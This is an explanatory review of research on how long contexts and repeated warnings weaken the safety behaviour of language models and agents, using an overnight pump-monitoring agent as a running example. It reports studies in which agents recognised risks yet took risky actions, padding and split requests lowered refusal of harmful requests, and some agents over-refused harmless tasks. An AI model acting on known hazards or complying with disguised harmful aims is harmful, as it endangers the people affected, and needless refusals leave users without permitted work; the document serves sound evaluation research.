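# How Long Contexts and Repeated Warnings Affect the Safety Behaviour of Language Models and Agents

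## What do context dilution and alarm fatigue mean for a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developers train it to be useful and safe. Its safety behaviour consists of refusing requests for help with serious harm, recognising hazards in a text or a planned action, and following the safety instructions of whoever runs it. Developers and researchers mostly train and test this behaviour on short inputs, such as one question or one paragraph. But models now read long documents, hold long conversations and work for hours on tasks with little supervision.

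Two ideas suggest how long contexts and repeated warnings could weaken safety behaviour. Context dilution is the hypothesis that a safety-relevant passage influences a language model less as it becomes a smaller share of the context. Alarm fatigue is a weaker response to a genuine warning after many false or dismissed ones. The term comes from hospitals and control rooms, where it describes tired and sceptical people, and it is not obvious that it describes anything in software.

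### Context, tokens and attention

A model's context is all the text it receives before it answers, including instructions, earlier conversation, documents and tool output. Models process this text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, 1,000 tokens are roughly 750 words. Each model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had a window of one million tokens, enough to hold several long novels.

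A model's context usually starts with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company or person who deploys the model. Material added during the work comes after it. A model working as an agent acts in steps through tools such as email, code or a browser. The model writes a command, software carries it out, and both the command and its result stay in the context when the model writes the next one. An agent's context therefore grows even when nobody types anything.

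Suppose an engineer leaves an agent in charge of a pump during an eight-hour overnight test. The system prompt has 1,000 tokens, 40 of which state a rule that the agent must stop the pump and call the engineer if the pressure goes above 8 bar. Every minute the agent fetches a log entry, notes that the pressure is normal and carries on. If each entry and reply take up 100 tokens, the context grows from 1,100 tokens after the first minute to 49,000 by the end of the test. In the last minute, the pressure reaches 9.2 bar. The rule's 40 tokens now make up 0.08 per cent of the context, down from 3.6 per cent after the first minute.

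Systems like this often also include a guard model, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Guard models mostly look for harmful language and requests, so one would be more likely to catch a planted message asking the agent to sabotage the pump than to catch a high reading. Long inputs are a problem for them too. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) point out in *LongGuard* that developers train and evaluate guard models almost exclusively on short text, while the texts they have to screen keep getting longer.

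How the agent responds to the last reading depends on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. Whenever the model produces a token, it weights every token before it and uses each in proportion to its weight. The weights always sum to one, so any weight on the 48,000 tokens of log leaves less for the rule, which is how dilution occurs. But the length of the log alone does not determine how much influence the rule loses. The model computes the weights from the content of the text, many times in parallel, and a single relevant line can draw a large weight even in a very long context. Researchers therefore have to measure how far attention to a dangerous passage falls, as Chen and colleagues did for six guard models.

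### Five meanings of a longer context

By the morning the pump agent's context has become "longer" in five senses, and experiments often change only one or two of them.

The simplest way a long context could affect a model is through its number of tokens. Long inputs may be hard for a model whatever they contain, for instance because few of its training texts were that long, or because it tracks word order less well at positions far beyond those common in training. To isolate this effect, an experimenter has to add length without adding harmless text. Chen and colleagues did this by filling the whole context with copies of one dangerous passage.

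In the pump log, the dangerous entry also makes up only 100 of 49,000 tokens, or about 0.2 per cent. If it had come in the first minute, it would have made up 9 per cent. Dilution therefore affects the dangerous entry as well as the rule. Chen and colleagues tested this by placing a single dangerous passage among harmless Wikipedia text, at lengths of up to 32,768 words. At the greatest length, guard models missed far more dangerous passages when the surrounding text was harmless than when the context was filled with copies of the passage.

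Distance is a separate factor from the log's length and the rarity of the dangerous entry. About 48,000 tokens lie between the rule at the top and the reading at the bottom. If the engineer's software repeated the rule once, just before the last reading, the distance would drop to almost nothing, but the log would be just as long and the dangerous entry just as rare.

The log also contains 479 examples of the agent looking at a reading and correctly carrying on. Language models pick up patterns from examples in their context without retraining (researchers call this in-context learning), and the pattern here is to carry on. Encyclopaedia articles of the same length would dilute the rule just as much but contain no such examples. Padding of this sort is therefore useful for isolating dilution, but it is a rather poor substitute for the log of a night's work.

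Finally, some of the text may be missing, which is called truncation. When a context nearly fills the window, agent software commonly deletes the oldest messages or replaces them with a summary. It usually keeps the system prompt, but a pump limit that the engineer mentioned in an ordinary message at ten in the evening can disappear. Truncation is easy to mistake for inattention because the pump runs past the limit in both cases. A record of the text that the model received at that step shows whether the limit was there for it to attend to.

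All of these can change together in a real session, so we can't identify the cause from a failure at dawn alone, and the right fix depends on the cause. Repeating the rule near the end of the context addresses distance and truncation, but the dangerous entry is still just as small a part of the log.

### Alarm fatigue in people

Much of the evidence on alarm fatigue comes from hospitals. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, uses the closely related term "alert fatigue" to describe how busy workers become desensitised to safety alerts and so ignore them or fail to respond properly. Researchers have not agreed on a more precise definition. In *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that many gave no formal definition. Their own broad working definition combines sensory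 overload, emotional strain and a gradual loss of responsiveness.

The number of alarms is easier to measure. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of five adult intensive care units over 31 days. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms against the stored signals and found that 88.8 per cent were false.

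False alarms result partly from a deliberate choice. Designers set thresholds low to miss as few emergencies as possible, a policy that *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls the fail-safe approach. The share of alarms that are false varies a good deal between studies. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a count in which only 15.3 per cent were false. Even a true alarm may require no action. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia (a dangerously fast heart rhythm), and 93 per cent of them concerned episodes too brief to warrant treatment.

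Software that warns doctors about prescriptions has a similar record. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent of alerts. Experts who reviewed the overrides judged between 29.4 and 100 per cent of them appropriate, depending on the study and the type of alert. Common reasons for overriding an alert were that the doctor meant to monitor the patient anyway, or that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. A high override rate is therefore weak evidence of fatigue, because some overrides reflect good judgement.

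Habituation, unlike reasoned distrust, is a response that fades with repetition whether or not the signal is right. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 22 people while showing them security warnings and ordinary software screens, most of them six times each. Activity in visual areas and several other regions fell steadily over the repeats, by broadly similar amounts for warnings and ordinary screens. Nobody had taught the participants that the warnings were false, so repetition alone was enough to reduce the response. However, the experiment did not ask them to act on the warnings, so it did not measure whether they would neglect a danger.

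People learn from experience to distrust an alarm. A warning sensor on the pump might catch 99 per cent of dangerous minutes and go off by mistake in only 1 per cent of harmless ones. If one minute in 10,000 is dangerous, the sensor will still produce about 100 false warnings for each true one, and an operator who expects the next warning to be false will be right about 99 times in 100. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe this base-rate problem as a main driver of fatigue among analysts who watch computer networks for intrusions. They cite measurements from one large site where only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

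Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe a submarine operator who stops believing a display full of false alarms. They consider this disbelief rational, but disastrous on the day of a real intrusion. It can be both because an operator who expects a warning to be false still has to decide whether to ignore it. For example, if a burst-pipe warning has a one in a hundred chance of being true, stopping the pump is still the right choice whenever a burst pipe would cost more than about a hundred times as much as a needless stop.

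These processes are hard to separate in real work. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate two of them using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. They compared desensitisation over time with cognitive overload, meaning more information than a clinician has the time or attention to sort. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder dropped by 30 per cent with each additional reminder per visit, and by another 10 per cent for every five-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. If clinicians were becoming desensitised, their acceptance of newly launched reminders should also have declined over the following months, but it did not. That test covered only six reminders, and an earlier study that they cite found a decline in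 acceptance from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. Since repeated reminders tend to carry little information, the results fit overload or distrust at least as well as they fit habituation.

### What carries over to a model

A deployed model does not tire during a session as a nurse does during a night shift, because its parameters, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same. (Engineers also call these weights, but they are different from the attention weights described above, which the model computes afresh for every token.) Only the context changes, so anything that looks like fatigue must come from what is in it. If the engineer copied the pump agent's entire context into a new session at dawn, the model would assign practically the same probabilities to its next step as in the session that had run all night.

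When an agent keeps notes from one session to the next, the notes don't change the model's parameters, because they reach the model as text in its context. Developers may later train a new version of the model on records of old sessions, which does change the parameters, but not during a session.

The emotional strain in the definition by Michels and colleagues has no obvious counterpart in a language model, and habituation has at most a loose one. Kirwan and colleagues describe two explanations of why the brain responds less to repeated sights. The first is that nerve cells need time to recover, which has no equivalent in a model. The second is that the brain responds less to what it has already predicted. This has a closer parallel, since developers train language models to predict text. If a context contains sixty rounds of a warning, a dismissal and a decision to carry on, a sixty-first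 round could be the likely continuation.

Reasoned distrust carries over to a language model more easily. If the sensor gave sixty false warnings during the night, the context would contain a record of them, and a capable model could draw the same conclusion from it as a person would. Even without that record, the model might distrust the warnings if a user told it to ignore them. PSNet describes a teenager in hospital who received a 38-fold overdose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had advised the ordering physician to "just ignore the alerts". Similar advice from a user would appear in the agent's context alongside the engineer's rule.

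These are reasons to look for alarm fatigue in models, but there are still few direct tests. Because a model's parameters are fixed, such tests are cleaner than any possible in a hospital. An experimenter can delete the sixty false warnings, leave the rest of the night unchanged, and rerun the last minute several hundred times.

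## How can weaker safety behaviour be told apart from a general loss of ability?

If the pump agent runs past 8 bar at dawn, the long overnight log may have weakened its safety behaviour, or it may have made the agent worse at reading in general. A model that misses a dangerous pressure in a log of 49,000 tokens might just as easily miss a harmless change in humidity, in which case the failure isn't specific to safety. The right fix depends on the cause, because more safety training won't help a model that can't find the pressure reading, and improving its ability to read long logs won't help if it finds the reading and carries on.

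### Long contexts and ordinary tasks

Irrelevant text made language models less accurate even when contexts were short. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 school maths problems models of the time could solve and added to each a sentence that didn't change the correct answer, such as a remark about somebody's shoe size. They generated hundreds of variants of each problem and counted a problem as consistently solved only if the model got every variant right. By this measure, the models consistently solved no more than 18 per cent of the problems they had solved in their original form. An instruction to ignore irrelevant information improved the results. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, ran a more controlled version with computer-generated problems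 and found that irrelevant text affected both the steps models chose and their arithmetic.

The position of the relevant text can matter too. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 10, 20 or 30 short passages, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied its position. Accuracy was highest when that passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1 per cent of the questions correctly from memory, with no passages, and in the worst cases it did worse than that with 20 or 30 passages.

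Later tests haven't confirmed this well-known U-shaped pattern as a general rule. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models mostly favoured the latest text, and that many did better with a fact in the middle of a long context than with one at the start. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber) moved a sentence through 11 positions in a test of 18 models and found no notable difference. Safety instructions usually sit at the very start of the context, and whether that is a good place for them seems to depend on the model and the task.

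A failure to find the relevant text may not fully explain these losses. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the text of a problem at the start of the context and the question at the end, with filler in between. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word. With contexts of 30,000 tokens, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2 per cent.

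Du and colleagues then made the filler progressively less distracting. Accuracy fell less with blank spaces than with essays, but it still fell. In the strictest version, they masked the filler so the model could not attend to it, which left only the distance between the problem and the question. Two small open models still lost between 7.9 and 50 percentage points at 30,000 tokens, depending on the task. Dilution can't explain this loss, because masked text receives no attention weight. Du and colleagues suspect that such distances were rare in the models' training data.

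Larger commercial models' scores fell less in the version with blank spaces. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost at most 7 points on any of four tasks, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school maths. The results for Claude are harder to trust. Its multiple-choice score dropped by 67.6 points, ten times as much as on any other task. The paper also reports identical figures for Claude on two quite different tasks, which looks like a copying error.

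Long contexts also affect the reasoning that more recent models write out before they answer. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long extracts from Shakespeare's plays in front of difficult science and maths questions. On the science questions, the accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3 to 57.6 per cent, while that of Gemini 3 Flash Preview stayed at 89.6 per cent. All five models in the main test wrote less reasoning after the extracts. An earlier, unrelated question in the conversation could have the same effect. It cut Gemini's reasoning on the science questions by 74 per cent, though accuracy fell by less than one point.

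Most of the missing reasoning would normally have come after the model's first answer, when it checks its work. To confirm this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning from one model, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue in different contexts. It stopped without further checks in 21 per cent of cases when the context held only the problem, and in 46 per cent when the context also held 16,000 tokens of filler. It also used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" much less often in the long context.

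These were maths problems, but the finding suggests a way in which the two explanations could turn out to be one. A comparison of the last reading with the limit is the sort of check that shorter reasoning might leave out. If so, one mechanism would produce both wrong sums and missed hazards, and the missed hazards would be a genuine safety problem without being a specifically safety-related one.

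Models differ greatly in how much ability they lose as contexts grow. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points, though one model lost nothing. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tested agents in environments that took increasing amounts of text to describe. Most models completed over 70 per cent of tasks at 8,000 tokens, but accuracy dropped quickly at greater lengths, where the leading commercial models were two to three times as accurate as the open ones.

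The type of task explains some of this variation. In *LEAPS* (2026), recall of facts stayed fairly steady between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, while the ability to track something that changes step by step declined smoothly. Similarly, in *Recursive Language Models* (2025), the best models of the time could find a single fact among more than a million tokens but struggled at far shorter lengths when the answer depended on almost every line. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, among others, mostly on tasks of 128,000 tokens. Several models did well on the basic versions, but scores fell sharply when the tasks became harder.

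Hazards differ in the same way. The agent only has to recall a single reading of 9.2 bar, but to detect a slow leak it may have to add up several hundred small losses through the night. A model could therefore reliably notice the first hazard at a context length where it almost always misses the second, and neither result would measure its willingness to stop the pump.

Tasks with longer contexts also tend to be harder, so a simple graph of success against length can mislead. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), where agents repaired web applications, difficulty explained failures better than context length did. Tasks with more repairs that depended on one another had longer contexts and more failures. But among runs with similar context lengths, success still fell as the number of dependent repairs rose. Within a single task, longer contexts went with slightly higher scores (a correlation of 0.11).

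### Controls for safety experiments

A safety experiment in a long context therefore needs a comparison with an ordinary task, preferably one of the same difficulty. One way to get this is to pair every harmful task with a harmless one on the same topic, as Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) did for the 110 harmful agent tasks they wrote for *AgentHarm*. For instance, instead of ordering a forged passport, the agent is asked to report a lost one to a consulate. The agent gets partial credit for the steps it completes, and a separate model judges whether it refused.

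An agent that can no longer use its tools does little harm, so its harm score falls just as it would if the agent had refused. The harmless twin of each task shows whether the agent could still have done the work. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded these tasks, in some cases with 200,000 tokens or more, and found that some agents' scores collapsed on both the harmful and the harmless versions.

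Refusals can also distort scores on the twins, because AgentHarm gives zero to a harmless task that the agent declines. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) therefore reports a second score that leaves out refused tasks. It found that much of the apparent loss of ability under several safety defences was over-refusal, as the agents did about as well as before on most of the tasks they attempted. But the second score overstates an agent's ability if it mostly refuses the difficult tasks, because the remaining tasks are easier.

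Twins of this kind test whether an agent can do a piece of work, not whether it notices a danger. For the pump, a closer match would be a neutral event that is just as easy to miss. The engineer could add a rule to the system prompt, next to the pressure rule and of the same length, requiring a note whenever the humidity goes above 60 per cent. One log entry would then contain such a reading. An agent that writes the note but ignores the pressure can clearly read the log. If an agent misses both, there is no reason to suspect its safety behaviour in particular.

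Padding needs controls too, because it is never quite neutral. Shi and colleagues found that an irrelevant sentence did more damage when it shared words with the problem. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, a single sentence that almost answered the question lowered accuracy, and the damage grew with the length of the context. Even the order of the sentences in the filler made a difference. (They work for Chroma, which sells tools that pick out short passages for models to read, so the company has an interest in showing that long contexts are unreliable.)

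Related text can also help a model. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gave a small model an unfinished sentence about the language people speak in Argentina. Its most likely continuations included "love" and "football". When a sentence about the main language of Russia came first, they changed to words such as "Spanish". In a safety experiment, encyclopaedia articles about fraud might similarly make it easier for a model to recognise a fraudulent request, and a crime novel might suggest that the request is fiction. Researchers can try several kinds of padding to see whether the effect comes from the length of the added text or from its subject.

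Researchers can also separate length from distance by moving the padding. Padding between a rule and the moment when it applies increases both, whereas padding in front of the rule increases only the length. Du and colleagues put 30,000 blank spaces in front of their maths and coding problems, and accuracy fell by up to 20 per cent even though the problem was right next to the question. Both arrangements change the share of dangerous text, which the repeated-passage control of Chen and colleagues is designed to keep constant.

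Some errors in long contexts are failures to give a usable answer rather than wrong judgements. At the greatest length that Chen and colleagues tested, four guard models produced output that software could not read as either "safe" or "unsafe" for between 6.5 and 39.7 per cent of texts, depending on the model. The scoring counted every such case as a wrong answer, so the models seemed to raise more false alarms on harmless texts than they actually did. It is better to report these cases separately.

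Truncation can mislead experimenters as well. A context-length pilot by Failure First, a small self-published project on AI in robots and other machines, shows how. The pilot placed safety instructions at the start of the context, followed by ordinary records from the machine's work as padding, and then a harmful instruction. It used one model with 1.5 billion parameters, very small by current standards, and tested five scenarios at each of five lengths. The model complied with the harmful instruction in four of the five scenarios with no padding, in two of five at each of 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and in four of five again at 15,000.

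The model's context window was only 4,096 tokens, so at 8,000 and 15,000 tokens the software silently cut off the beginning of the context, including the safety instructions. These two longest conditions therefore can't show whether a model pays less attention to its instructions in a long context. The project's report nevertheless interprets the results as a U-shaped curve and proposes that safety instructions have an "effective range" of context lengths.

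The report recognises this and attributes the high rate of compliance at 15,000 tokens to the missing instructions. That explanation doesn't fit the result at 8,000 tokens, where the instructions were also missing but the model complied no more often than at 500. The differences between lengths are more likely to be due to chance. With only five scenarios, a result of four out of five is compatible with a true rate of about 38 to 96 per cent, and two out of five with a rate of about 12 to 77 per cent. The automatic grader also had a false-positive rate of 30.8 per cent. In addition, the model complied four times out of five without any padding, so it had very little safety behaviour for longer contexts to weaken.

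The report lists most of these weaknesses and warns that the pattern may be noise. Counting the tokens before each run would have revealed the truncation. Another easy check is to ask the model to repeat the first line of its instructions. Truncation may be harder to notice in agents, since they can sometimes recover what they have lost. *LOCA-bench* reports that agents repeated earlier tool calls when truncation removed the results, so part of the damage was extra work.

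### Discernment and willingness to refuse

Suppose that an experiment passes all these checks, and a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests in a short context but only 70 per cent in a long one. This could still mean two different things. The model may have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may have become less willing to refuse anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two with a pair of measures called discriminability (d′) and criterion (c):

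d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the refusal rate on harmful requests and F is the refusal rate on harmless ones. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, about 84 per cent becomes 1 and about 16 per cent becomes −1.

The formulas assume that each request gives the model some impression of harmfulness, which we can imagine as a number. Harmless requests produce numbers scattered around a low average, and harmful requests produce numbers scattered just as widely around a higher one. The model refuses whenever the number exceeds a threshold. Discriminability is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them. It is zero at the midpoint, positive for a model that is reluctant to refuse and negative for one that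 refuses readily. The measures can be useful even if nobody finds such a number inside the model, but this description has to be roughly right.

The following invented figures show one model in a short context and two ways it might change in a long one.

| Invented case | Harmful requests refused (H) | Harmless requests refused (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short context | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
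| Long context, less willing to refuse | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| Long context, less discerning | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |

For the short context, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28, so the difference is 2.56 and the sum is zero. In both long contexts the model refuses 70 per cent of harmful requests, so a test containing only harmful requests would give the same result for both. If the model refuses 2 per cent of harmless requests, it distinguishes the two kinds of request as well as it did in the short context but refuses less of both. If it refuses 30 per cent of harmless requests, it has lost more than half of its discriminability, while its general willingness to refuse hasn't changed.

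These two cases need different remedies. Suppose the developer adds an instruction to be more cautious, which lowers the threshold for refusing until the model again refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests. The model that had only become less willing to refuse would then refuse about 10 per cent of harmless requests, as it did in the short context. The model that had become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones would refuse about 59 per cent of the harmless ones, and most users would stop using it.

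One experiment suggests that instructions work mostly by moving the model's threshold for refusing, called the criterion. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same harmful and harmless requests under many different system prompts. Some prompts told the model to prioritise refusing unsafe requests, and others told it to answer directly where possible. All 13 models had a lower criterion under the refusing prompts, averaging 0.30 compared with 0.55 under the answering ones. Discriminability changed less, and not in the same direction for every model. More detailed safety instructions also made the models refuse more often, without reliably making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

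The experiment didn't vary the length of the context, and it has limits even for short requests. Because of the cost, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three leading commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests. They also counted every response other than a refusal as a failure to refuse, so a model that answered a harmful request with safe advice scored as if it had missed the harm.

Both measures become unreliable when refusal rates are close to 0 or 100 per cent. Suppose that a long context lowers z(H) by one unit. A model that refused 50 per cent of harmful requests would then refuse 16 per cent, which is easy to detect. A model that refused 99.9 per cent would then refuse 98.2 per cent, a difference of about one refusal in a test with 50 requests. A model that refuses nearly everything may therefore look immune to long contexts because the test is too easy. This problem affects the study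 by Hadeliya and colleagues, where GPT-5 already had a very high refusal rate without padding.

When the refusal rate is 0 or 100 per cent, z is infinite. The usual solution is to add half a refusal to the count and one request to the total before calculating the rate, as *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) does in a study of models that predict their own refusals. This keeps z finite but makes it depend on the size of the test. A model that refuses 50 out of 50 harmful requests gets a z(H) of 2.33, while one that refuses 500 out of 500 gets 3.09, although neither has made a mistake. It is better to choose requests that the model refuses only some of the time in a short context, so that the refusal rate can rise or fall.

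Signal detection theory can't replace the harmless twins. A model that no longer understands what it reads will also confuse harmful with harmless requests, so a lower d′ may result from a general loss of ability. To see whether the loss is specific to safety, researchers would have to compare it with the loss on a neutral distinction, such as telling cooking requests from gardening requests. They would need to test both distinctions at the same context lengths, and d′ would have to be similar for both in the short context.

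### Knowing about a hazard and acting on it

A model may also act unsafely because it did not know that something was dangerous. The simplest way to rule this out is to ask it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, did this for nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They first had agents work on 144 tasks in an environment where another language model simulated the tools. From the 934 resulting records, they kept 328 distinct ones that contained a risky action and built three tests from each.

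In the knowledge test, the model read a short description of the record and had to say whether the agent's behaviour was risky. For example, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. In the identification test, the model judged the full record, with all its commands and results. The execution test cut off the record just before the risky action and let the model continue as the agent. Another model rated the safety of this continuation from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as a pass.

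All the models passed the knowledge test more than 98 per cent of the time. Their pass rates on the identification test ranged from 60.3 to 88.4 per cent. The paper's abstract gives the drop between the two tests as more than 23 per cent, although the averages in its introduction, 98.4 and 78.2 per cent, are only about 20 points apart. On the execution test, no model's pass rate was above 26 per cent, and the average was 13.3 per cent. The gap between identifying risks and avoiding them was no smaller in more capable models, but all the models in this comparison are now old.

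These agents seem to have known about the hazards, usually recognised them in a record and gone ahead anyway. When Tang and colleagues added safety guidelines to the prompt, GPT-4o's pass rate in the execution test rose from 9.1 to 53.6 per cent. It rose to 72.3 per cent when a second copy of the model reviewed each proposed action using a short summary. A model that improves this much without retraining must already have had much of the ability it needed. However, an agent could also pass by doing very little, so these gains are more convincing if it still finishes its harmless tasks.

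The gaps between the three tests are harder to interpret. Every item in the first two was risky, and a model passed by answering "yes", so a model that called everything risky would have had a perfect score. Without harmless items, we can't measure F or calculate d′. Suppose the models would have called 50 per cent of harmless descriptions risky, but only 9 per cent of harmless records. Together with the average pass rates, these invented figures give a d′ of about 2.1 for both tests. The models would then have been about as good at recognising risks in full records as in descriptions, but less inclined to call a record risky.

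Pass rates in the execution test are very low partly because Tang and colleagues kept only records in which an agent had already done something risky. The test therefore starts at points where agents tend to go wrong, and it overstates how often the same agents would act unsafely in ordinary work. The drop between the first two tests isn't evidence of an effect of length, because a full record is not only longer than a short description but also more detailed and more complicated.

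The three-part design would still work well for long contexts if researchers repeated it with short and long versions of the same situation and included harmless cases. For the pump, they could ask the model in a fresh session whether 9.2 bar is dangerous when the limit is 8. They could then make two copies of the full overnight context, ask in one whether any reading had gone above the limit, and let the agent carry on in the other to see what it does. They need separate copies because asking the question would direct the agent's attention to the reading. A correct answer shows that the model can find the reading when asked, but not that it would have noticed it by itself.

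## Do models refuse harmful requests less often when the input is long?

Most language models still refuse a harmful request that appears openly somewhere in a long text. They refuse far less often when they have to infer the harmful aim from scattered pieces, and most do worse still when the text is longer. This evidence comes from tests in which the model reads one long input and answers once. These tests are easier to interpret than a long conversation or working session, where effects can build up over time.

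### Requests about a long document

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests a common use of long contexts, in which a user pastes in a document and asks the model to do something with it. Its 1,543 cases cover seven safety issues and six types of task. The documents average 5,424 words, or roughly 7,000 tokens, which is short by current standards. The models write free-form answers, as they would for a real user. Most of the 16 models tested gave safe answers in fewer than 55 per cent of cases.

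Lu and colleagues also gave the models each instruction without its document. Models that were safe with the instructions alone were not always safe with the documents added, so a test with short prompts is a poor guide to which model will be safest with a long text.

The two scores are not directly comparable, however. In the long version, each model answered every case twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with the instruction after it, and the case counted as safe only if both answers were safe. In the short version, one safe answer was enough. This difference in scoring can only make the long version look worse. Suppose the documents had no effect and a model gave a safe answer 75 per cent of the time. If its two answers to a case were independent, both would be safe only 56 per cent of the time, and the model would seem to have lost 19 points. In practice, two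 answers to the same case probably agree more often than independent answers would, which makes the distortion smaller.

Removing the document changes the task as well as the length. If a user asks for a hateful rewrite of an article, the model has nothing to rewrite once the article is gone. This may explain some of the difference between the two versions.

Lu and colleagues found that a relevant document can make unsafe answers more likely, and so can a longer input. Dilution doesn't explain the effect of relevance, since an unrelated document of the same length would take up just as much of the context. A relevant document supplies material for a harmful answer, and it may also make the request look like ordinary editing. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that even random filler text could get past a model's safety training, so length can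 matter without relevance.

Free-form answers show what a user would receive, but not why an answer was unsafe. The model may have misinterpreted the task, failed to detect the dangerous passage, or detected it and answered unsafely anyway. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in another paper called *LongSafety*, tried to separate these possibilities with LongSafetyBench, a set of about 1,000 multiple-choice items averaging 41,900 tokens. In some items only the question is harmful, in others part of the accompanying text is harmful, and in the rest the whole text is harmful, as with extracts from crime fiction.

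Most questions have four options, which represent misunderstanding the task, failing to find the relevant information, recognising the danger but responding unsafely, and responding safely. A model counts as aware of the harm if it picks either of the last two options, and as responding safely only if it picks the last.

Before any extra safety training, six small open models scored 56 to 73 per cent for awareness but only 37 to 51 per cent for safe responses. The gap of 15 to 32 points resembles the one Tang and colleagues found between recognising a risk and avoiding it. But random guessing among the four options would give 50 per cent for awareness and 25 per cent for safe responses, so the lowest awareness score is only 6 points above chance. The options also reveal the danger, which a real request wouldn't do. A model that picks the safe option from a list might still write an unsafe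 answer, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their format doesn't test free answers.

The benchmark has results for settings of 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, but these numbers seem to be limits on the length of an item rather than actual lengths. No model's score for safe responses changed by more than about 6 points between the shortest and the longest setting, and the largest change was an improvement. These small changes may not mean that length hardly matters, because at the 32,000-token setting the software cut the middle out of any longer item, and the average item is longer than that. Some items may therefore have lost the passage that made them dangerous. Between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens no score moved by more than 0.6 points, as we would expect if few items were long enough for the difference to matter. The benchmark also has no short versions of its questions, so it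 can't show whether the models would have responded more safely to the same danger in a short text.

### Explicit requests and inferred aims

A more informative design keeps the harmful aim fixed while varying the length of the text and how openly the text states that aim. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test 15 models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection that safety researchers often use.

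Fu and colleagues wrote four versions of each request. In the explicit version, the full request appears word for word at one point in the context. In the other three, it is split into pieces. Depending on the version, the model has to combine two pieces, follow a chain of three, or fill in a missing link between four. Every version ends with the same neutral question asking the model to put the information together. They tested each version without padding, and padded with extracts from old books to a context of 16,000 or 64,000 tokens.

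Another language model then scored every answer from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the answer completely fulfilled the harmful aim. The figures below give the share of "safe" answers, meaning those that scored below 5. This share overstates how often the models refused, because it includes vague answers, confused answers, and answers with some prohibited content that didn't quite do what the request asked.

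Explicit requests caused few problems even in long contexts. On average, 100 per cent of answers were safe without padding, 96 per cent at 16,000 tokens and 95 per cent at 64,000. Six models scored 100 per cent at 64,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Flash was the clear exception, falling to 72 per cent at 16,000 tokens and 55 per cent at 64,000. The other 14 models averaged 97 per cent at 64,000 tokens.

When the models had to infer the aim, the averages were much lower even before any padding, at 60 per cent with two pieces, 54 per cent with a chain of three and 52 per cent with a missing link. At 64,000 tokens they had fallen to 45, 41 and 40 per cent. Almost all of this decline came with the first 16,000 tokens, and quadrupling the length after that lowered the averages by only about one more point. Splitting the request lowered the averages much more than padding did, so a developer who tested only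 the effect of length, using openly stated requests, would have missed the larger drop.

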